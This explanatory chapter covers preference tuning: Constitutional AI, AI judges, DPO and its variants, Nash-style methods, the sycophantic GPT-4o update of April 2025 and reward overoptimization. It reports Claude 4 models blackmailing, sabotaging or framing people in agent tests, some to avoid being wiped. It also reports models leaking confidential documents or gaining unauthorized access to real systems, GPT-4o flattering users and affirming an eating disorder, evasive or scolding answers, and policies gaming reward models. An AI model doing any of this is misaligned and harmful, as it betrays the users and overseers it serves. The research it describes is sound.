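The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, picking a principle at random for each round. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, together with the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests to keep it useful.

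The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, but the critiques were often inaccurate. In a shoplifting example, the fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although no child reader had been mentioned. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked about as well. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

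In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two new answers to the wifi prompt. Suppose answer A is a bare refusal, and answer B explains the problem and suggests asking the neighbor for a guest password. A separate language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, both answers and a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's input ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers read the probabilities it gives to (A) and (B). If these are 15% and 60%, rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 20% and 80%.

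Those percentages become the label. With r for the reward model's score, the loss for this pair is

−0.8 × log sigmoid(rB − rA) − 0.2 × log sigmoid(rA − rB)

If the feedback model gives B an 80% chance of being the better response, the reward model's training loss is lowest when it also gives B an 80% chance, which happens when B scores 1.39 higher than A. An ordinary label would treat B as 100% certain to be better, and training would keep pushing the scores apart. The percentages worked much better than ordinary labels. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 100%, and the policies learned to give more extreme answers. It helped to limit the labels to between 40% and 60%, so that even the most confident label corresponded to a score gap of only 0.41.

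The remaining steps are the same as in standard RLHF. The reward model learns from 182,831 AI-labeled harmlessness pairs and 135,296 human-labeled helpfulness pairs. PPO then trains the fine-tuned model against this reward model, which makes answers like B more likely in response to the wifi prompt. People still provided all the helpfulness labels, the principles and a few worked examples for the models to follow.

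### How it compared with human labels

Contractors then chatted with pairs of models and chose between their answers. Bai and colleagues found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained with AI feedback were also almost never evasive.

Differences in instructions made this an imperfect test of AI labels against human ones. The researchers told the contractors judging the models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human labels came from the earlier project, whose contractors had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. The human-trained model therefore lost points for evasiveness it had learned from its data. Human labelers with the new instructions might have done as well as the feedback model. But with the feedback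 model, the researchers could revise a principle and relabel everything without hiring people to label the data again.

Models trained too much against AI feedback scolded users or added stock reassurances. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one correctly said no, then told the user that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

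### The costs and biases of AI judges

According to Lambert, a human preference label costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, labeling the harmlessness pairs for Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 with people and under $2,000 with a model. The lower price has opened up preference tuning to academic groups and small companies, which often rely on public AI-labeled datasets such as UltraFeedback.

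Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Adding more labels averages out much of the noise, which varies from label to label, but a model trained on them learns the repeated bias more thoroughly. Language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models and to favor long answers, so a policy trained on their labels can earn reward by copying the judge's style or padding its answers. Choosing principles at random, as in Constitutional AI, makes the labels less dependent on the wording of any one principle, but it can't remove a preference the judge has under every principle.

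Calling human judges "low bias" seems generous, because Anthropic's contractors consistently rewarded evasive answers and OpenAI's had rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences. The more useful difference may be that human and AI judges make different mistakes, so each can help catch the other's.

Early tests found that AI labels could replace human ones entirely, but Lambert notes that these tests mostly covered chat. Later work used a wider range of tasks, including some reasoning, and got the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. NVIDIA has used such a mix in its models. Nobody has published a broad study of the right balance, and companies still treat their human data as a major advantage. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human labels eventually. Some developers have trained special models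 to act as judges, but leading general models now judge well enough that few published recipes use the special ones.

### Claude's constitution and character

Lambert reports that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and has updated the constitution. Anthropic has also experimented with principles written by outside groups. The current constitution describes how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals, and leaves room for judgment in ambiguous situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude review training documents against the constitution, and warned in their instructions that refusing to engage is often the worse choice.

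Bai and colleagues expected that the method could also shape a model's tone and personality. Developers now call this character training, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists developing and implementing a persona for Claude among the team's tasks. The published evidence on character training is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on written rules, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The original model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of 313 dangerous requests disguised as math problems. The rate for the trained versions was at most 1.4% after either stage.

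On a broader test, however, the share of answers a judge flagged as subtly misaligned rose from 1% to between 15% and 40.5%, depending on how the researchers presented the rules. Some of these answers were only politically sensitive, and none showed blatant misalignment. But in one office scenario, two of the trained models sent confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model had declined to do.

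OpenAI also has a public document, the Model Spec, describing how its models should behave, and it has used written policies more directly in training. When answers are compared in the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, only the feedback model sees a principle, and the model being trained learns from the resulting scores. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and other reasoning models, the model being trained refers to the safety or behavior policies itself. A model that knows a policy may be able to apply it to cases nobody labeled, if it recalls the policy correctly and acts on it. Anthropic has recently moved in the same direction by teaching Claude what its constitution contains.

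### Teaching Claude why

The Claude 4 models, from 2025, sometimes behaved very badly in tests where they worked as agents, using tools to carry out a task. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that someone named Kyle is about to wipe it and finds emails about Kyle's affair. Models often chose to blackmail him. Almost all of Anthropic's safety training at the time used ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that, in such unfamiliar settings, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, partly from science fiction. It behaved even worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

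They tested remedies by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 and measuring how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, which it resists while discussing its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
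| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behavior in nearly the same situation had little effect on their own. To get answers that discussed values, the researchers added instructions about honesty and openness when generating the examples, then removed the instructions before training. The explanations were part of the visible answers because these datasets had no separate reasoning trace.

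In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. One example, which the researchers picked at random, involves a security architect for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive step that affects more than 10% of the network, but attacks are moving faster than they can respond, and the architect asks how far to raise that limit. Claude declines to name a number because that decision should involve the people who run and oversee the grid. It suggests allowing immediate automatic responses only when they are low-impact and easy to reverse.

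To make this data, Claude wrote dilemmas based on parts of the constitution, answered them, and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part more closely. The rewriting step is much like the 2022 revisions, but it uses a fuller document instead of a one-line principle. This step made a large difference, as the rate of misbehavior was 19% without it.

Gains from the advice data are also better evidence of a general improvement, because that data looks so different from the test. On Anthropic's broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice behaved better than those trained on imitations of the test. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. On *AM-Bench* (2026), a separate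 test of agents, Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave full reasons 99.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic changed much else between these models, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the data.

A second approach trained the base model on synthetic documents before it learned to chat. Claude wrote imitation blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, as well as stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form. They had not fully adopted the constitution, however, since they still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

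### How far the training carries over

Other researchers have found small-scale support for teaching models the reasons for a behavior. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen models with about 4 billion parameters. Behaviors such as putting final answers in a box and showing concern for animal welfare carried over to new situations better when the training data included the reason for them.

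It is less clear whether the benefit survives the rest of training. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model, and those that had studied the constitution kept their advantage, but this reinforcement learning itself targeted harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in tests close to their subject, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on either kind of document scored about the same. OpenAI used different documents and described its results as early, so they don't refute Anthropic's, but they suggest that a large amount of later training on other tasks can undo what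 a model learned from documents. Anthropic did not test this when it had Claude agents carry out alignment training on other models in August 2026.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was blunter, writing from inside Anthropic that December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of *Teaching Claude Why*, which compare one training set with another, because a method can generalize much better than the alternatives and still fail in situations nobody thought to test. Kutasov and colleagues themselves warned that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

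Incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026 support this caution. Claude models running without their usual cyber safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security, including a misconfigured test environment that let models reach the internet. It also identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

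## Direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model

OpenAI and Anthropic fitted a reward model to people's choices and then trained the policy against it with PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, derives the DPO loss from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. Developers can minimize this loss on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Later comparisons found that PPO produces slightly better models, but many developers chose DPO anyway because it is much simpler to run.

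### Deriving the loss

The exact solution gives the best policy for a reward as reference(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z, where Z is a sum that developers can't compute. Rafailov and colleagues ran this formula backwards. They started with a policy and solved for the reward that would make it the best one. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log policy(answer) = log reference(answer) + reward/β − log Z

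and rearranging gives

reward = β × log(policy(answer) / reference(answer)) + β × log Z

The first term is easy to compute, because a model's probability for an answer is just the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Z is still there, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards:

P(judge prefers chosen) = sigmoid(reward chosen − reward rejected)

Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both rewards therefore contain the same β × log Z, and the subtraction removes it. What remains inside the sigmoid is the margin:

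margin = β × log(policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)) − β × log(policy(rejected) / reference(rejected))

The DPO loss is −log sigmoid(margin), averaged over all pairs. This is the usual loss for a reward model, but each score is replaced by β times the policy's log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward.

The algebra works in the earlier example with two possible answers. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 0.5, the best policy moved the answers from 50% each to 88% and 12%. Their implicit rewards are 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5), or 0.28, and 0.5 × log(0.12/0.5), or −0.72. These differ by 1, as the true rewards do, and each is lower than its true reward by β × log Z, which is 0.72.

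The substitution doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent within the Bradley-Terry framework. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, because such a difference changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

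DPO also needs much less compute and memory than PPO. It uses only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model, and it generates no answers during training. Lambert points out that developers can compute the reference model's probabilities for the whole training file in advance and then unload the model.

### One preference pair, step by step

Take a pair in which the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20, or about two in a billion, and the rejected answer −18. These are ordinary values for a short text, since each token multiplies in another number below 1. With β at 0.1, here is the starting point and two places where training might lead:

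| | Chosen, log-probability | Rejected, log-probability | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result A | −19 | −21 | 0.1 and −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Result B | −22 | −24 | −0.2 and −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

In result A, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 1 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 3. The margin is 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4, so the policy's implicit rewards predict that a judge would prefer the chosen answer 60% of the time.

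The gradient of the loss determines what happens next. An update changes the parameters in proportion to

β × sigmoid(−margin) × (gradient of log policy(chosen) − gradient of log policy(rejected))

The part in parentheses raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The sigmoid sets the pair's weight, which is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and 0.40 in result A. A pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88, while a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

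### When both answers become less likely

Result B has the same loss as result A, but the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely than at the start. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which is just as wide in B because the rejected answer's probability has fallen by an even larger factor. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says it is common in DPO training. One likely reason is that the same parameters produce both answers, which often share much of their wording, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely tends to make the chosen one less likely too.

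An ordinary reward model has the same blind spot, but it does no harm there, because subtracting 0.3 from both scores in result A gives the scores in result B without changing any predictions. In DPO the scores also determine the policy's probabilities, and subtracting 0.3 from both makes both answers 20 times less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, other answers to the prompt must have become more likely, and the pair contains no information about whether those answers are any good. Under PPO, the policy would start to write those answers and the reward model would score them, but DPO lacks this check because it never samples from the policy.

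Lambert reports that researchers suspect that displacement encourages behavior the training data doesn't address, but that its practical effect is not well understood. Some modified losses, such as Cal-DPO and AlphaPO, reduce displacement.

### From a slow start to wide use

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled one, GPT-2 Large completed movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference model, outperforming even PPO with direct access to the classifier's score.

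The second task, run with a 6-billion-parameter model, was the Reddit summarization that Stiennon and colleagues had used at OpenAI. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO also beat PPO on news articles, which neither model had trained on.

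The third task, based on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, gave weaker evidence. The only PPO model the researchers could find for it did no better than an untuned base model, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO performed similarly or better.

Few people used DPO in the first few months after its release in May 2023. According to Lambert, people first had to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters). Developers were still looking that September, when *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* described a trial of three learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00001, in which the lowest worked best.

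The model that made DPO popular was Zephyr-7B, from October 2023, which started from the open-weight model Mistral 7B. *Zephyr* (2023) gives a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 for DPO, 40 times lower than for the supervised fine-tuning before it. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 64,000 prompts. As Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, each prompt has four answers from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. No person had to compare anything. These were the results on two chat tests of the time:

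| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.3 |

Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, roughly matched Meta's RLHF-trained model, which had ten times as many. However, GPT-4 judged both tests used in this comparison and had also rated the training data, which probably helped Zephyr. Zephyr trailed the larger model on three of four academic tests. After one pass through the data, it ranked every training pair correctly, a sign of severe overfitting, yet its developers made three passes for the final version.

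Ai2 used DPO for Tülu 2, and Lambert also lists Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Nemotron is more than 50 times larger than the largest model in the original DPO experiments. An earlier method, SLiC-HF, also trained models directly on preference pairs, but it was never widely adopted.

### What the variants change

The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code, and researchers have proposed dozens of changes to it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains the best-known ones by the problem each is meant to solve.

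Identity preference optimization (IPO) is meant to reduce overfitting. Most pairs have a single label, which DPO treats as certain, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. At β = 0.1, even a predicted preference of 95% requires the policy to change the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 6 trillion. IPO instead minimizes the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. This penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short of it, so training doesn't keep widening the margin.

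Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, while DPO needs a comparison between two answers. KTO can therefore use a click on a thumbs-down button, which DPO can't. Its loss function treats good and bad labels asymmetrically, following the theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

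Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drops the reference model and combines preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to reproduce the chosen answer as usual, while a small extra term compares the odds of the two answers and penalizes the rejected one.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also works without a reference model, and is designed to correct a bias toward length. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. Raising each token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 2 to the total for a 200-token answer but only 0.5 for a 50-token one, so it is easier to widen the margin when the chosen answer is long. SimPO uses the average per token instead, and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a set amount. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but Lambert warns that ORPO and SimPO are more sensitive to the learning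 rate.

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, compared these methods on the same data. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter base models on example conversations and then applied each method to UltraFeedback. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the test, with a statistical correction for length:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.8% | 8.5% |
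| DPO | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| IPO | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| KTO | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| ORPO | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| SimPO | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7% | 22.1% |

None of the four older variants clearly improved on DPO. The low scores for IPO and ORPO may be due as much to their settings as to the methods, since settings that suit one loss may not suit another.

As margins grow during training, the weight sigmoid(−margin) shrinks, so the pairs have less and less effect. LSC-DPO lowers β when margins get large, which keeps the weight near a target. It did best on both models, but the researchers who ran the comparison also designed it, and new methods often look best when their designers test them.

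DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens before applying the sigmoid, so one very large change can outweigh many small changes in the wrong direction. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the sigmoid to each piece of the answer, which can be as short as a single token, and then adds up the results.

### Why PPO came out slightly ahead

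Later researchers compared DPO with PPO more carefully. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares models trained with each method on a wide variety of preference datasets and evaluations, and also tests better reward models and different training prompts. Lambert draws on several such reports to conclude that reinforcement learning outperforms DPO, but that DPO is only "a hair behind".

This reverses the original result, perhaps partly because PPO is hard to tune and the early baselines were weak. There are also reasons to expect a real difference, even though the two methods have the same objective. The derivation guarantees the same answer only when training finds the exact optimum, which never happens with finite data.

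*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a counter-example. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. A policy that gives A 10%, B 0% and C 90% has the lowest possible DPO loss, because B's log-ratio is minus infinity, which makes the margin infinite. This policy is the worst choice under the RLHF objective, because giving C any probability makes the KL divergence infinite. Real language models give every text some probability, but the same failure can occur with answers that the reference model would almost never write.

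The counter-example is a problem of coverage, meaning how well the answers in the data represent those a policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi describe a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data covers whatever any policy might write. PPO needs the data to cover only what the best policy would write. The answers PPO samples during training add no human judgments, but they show where the policy has drifted, and the KL penalty applies to them directly. A hybrid method called HyPO gets the same benefit by adding a KL penalty, measured on fresh answers, to DPO's loss on the fixed pairs.

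Another explanation is that a separate reward model generalizes better than DPO's implicit one. A reward model can score answers that nobody compared, including answers to prompts without any labels, and PPO trained on extra prompts of this kind in the original summarization experiment. Raheja and Pochhi, however, count the reward model's performance on unfamiliar answers as a source of error in RLHF that DPO avoids.

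The evidence is perhaps strongest for on-policy data. Tsai and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2024), who found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the data fully explained the advantage of training on fresh answers. The advantage seemed to come from the current policy having written them. The answers may not need to be perfectly fresh, however, since Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that updating the model that generated them only every few steps worked as well as updating it continuously.

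Lambert argues that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data, and he advises newcomers to change their dataset before they change their loss. Hyperparameter tuning can also matter more than the algorithm. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, switching between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, while DPO and SimPO differed by half a point or less in the table above. A team that can try many datasets with DPO in the time it takes to get PPO working may well end up with the better model. Lambert nevertheless expects reinforcement learning to become more widely used, because developers who train reasoning models are already improving their systems for it.

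### Collecting new pairs during training

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but trains on new preference pairs instead of a fixed dataset. In each round, the current model writes two answers to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and the pair goes into the next update. The training data therefore changes along with the model. But developers must again generate and judge answers during training, which is much of the work that DPO had let them avoid.

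This approach depends on the model happening to write a good answer. If each sample has a one in a thousand chance of being excellent, a pair will include an excellent answer only about 0.2% of the time, so the judge will rarely get to choose one. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for less familiar answers. The method represents each pair of answers by numbers taken from inside the language model and checks how well earlier comparisons cover similar pairs. Poorly covered pairs get a larger bonus, so the policy is slower to abandon a kind of answer after a few unfavorable comparisons. In the paper's tests, this method used preference data more efficiently than existing methods.

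### Preferences that go in circles

DPO and the usual form of RLHF both assume that every answer has a single score, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. A group of judges can easily violate this. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

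Nash-style methods look for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. When both players use such a policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy. In the example, a policy that always gives A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins at least half the time against any other policy.

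Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds such a policy in steps. At each step, the reward for an answer is its chance of beating an answer from the current policy. The next policy is the exact solution to the RLHF objective for that reward, with the current policy as the reference model. Under ideal conditions, the average of all the policies approaches the Nash equilibrium.

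Nobody can calculate these win rates for every answer, so Rosset and colleagues also designed a practical version. Tsai and colleagues, at the software company Synopsys, rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on two small open-weight assistants. Each of its three rounds used a different third of UltraFeedback's prompts:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o contributes a sixth.
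2. GPT-4o scores all six from 0 to 6.
3. Any answer with a score of at least 5 becomes the chosen answer in pairs with answers scoring at least 2 points lower. A gap of 1 point is enough when the small model's answer beats GPT-4o's.
4. The model trains on these pairs, and on some from earlier rounds, with the ordinary DPO loss.

GPT-4o also judged the final test, in which each model's answers competed with GPT-4o's own. These are the win rates after correction for length:

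| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |

The tuned Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had a win rate of 41.4%. When larger open-weight models replaced GPT-4o as the annotators, the two small models kept 62% and 82% of their gains.

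GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, so some of the improvement may come from the models becoming more like GPT-4o. Answers also became much longer, from about 1,400 to 7,500 characters for Mistral, and the correction for length may not work well for answers that long. Each result comes from a single training run, with models that were current in 2024. The full procedure took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

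The game theory may not explain much of the gain either. When Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's answers and kept only its scores, Llama's win rate was 37.0%, the same as for DPO on fixed pairs. They caution that these two runs differed in other ways, but the result suggests that much of the gain came from a stronger model's good answers. Leaving out the pairs from earlier rounds also lowered the win rate by 9 to 10 points, while changing the number of answers per prompt had little effect.

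The experiments also did not test circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though these are the reason for using a Nash-style method. The practical version could hardly have captured them, because GPT-4o scores each answer with a number, and numbers always form a consistent ranking. The new pairs for a given prompt in a round can therefore never form a cycle.

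## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Two problems that researchers had already measured seem to have caused this. Training a model too heavily on an imperfect score can lower its real quality, and people often like answers that agree with them even when those answers are wrong.

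### What users saw and what OpenAI had changed

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Bloomberg reported a test, quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

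By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. That night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each, it ran supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with separate reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

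Adding a new signal can change which answer scores highest even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 1.06 to 0.87. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 1.23 to 1.14. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't disclose how it weighted its signals. Thumbs ratings also come from the person the model has just flattered, whereas InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to other people's prompts.

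### The warnings before release

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of the checks before release measured it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

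The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The update had trained the model partly on the same kind of clicks, so a good result was almost certain.

OpenAI was less sure about the cause than about the sequence of events. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer statement of May 2 was more careful, offering an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed in combination. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither statement describes an experiment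 that removed one change at a time, and OpenAI did not go as far as saying that thumbs-up clicks caused the flattery.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users try new versions early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It planned to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight when training on feedback.

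### How a rising score can hide falling quality

Measuring over-optimization with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

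Two formulas fit the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The score starts at 0. The number α reflects how quickly optimization raises the score, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.

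For best-of-n, the formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the KL divergence is 4 and returns to zero when it is 16. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Losing all the gains would take about 24 million answers, more than anyone is likely to sample.

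For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55. Training can reach such divergences much more easily, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the results correctly. Larger proxies had a lower β and so tolerated more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, performed better at the start but peaked at almost the same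 KL divergence.

The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy's answers become less like the ones in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors alone would make progress slower than it looks but would not reverse it. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise, and the two varied equally, half of every increase in the proxy's score would be real.

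In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. According to their theory, the KL divergence worth using grows with the logarithm of that number, so collecting ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3. They tested this by selecting or reweighting sampled answers and did not train a policy.

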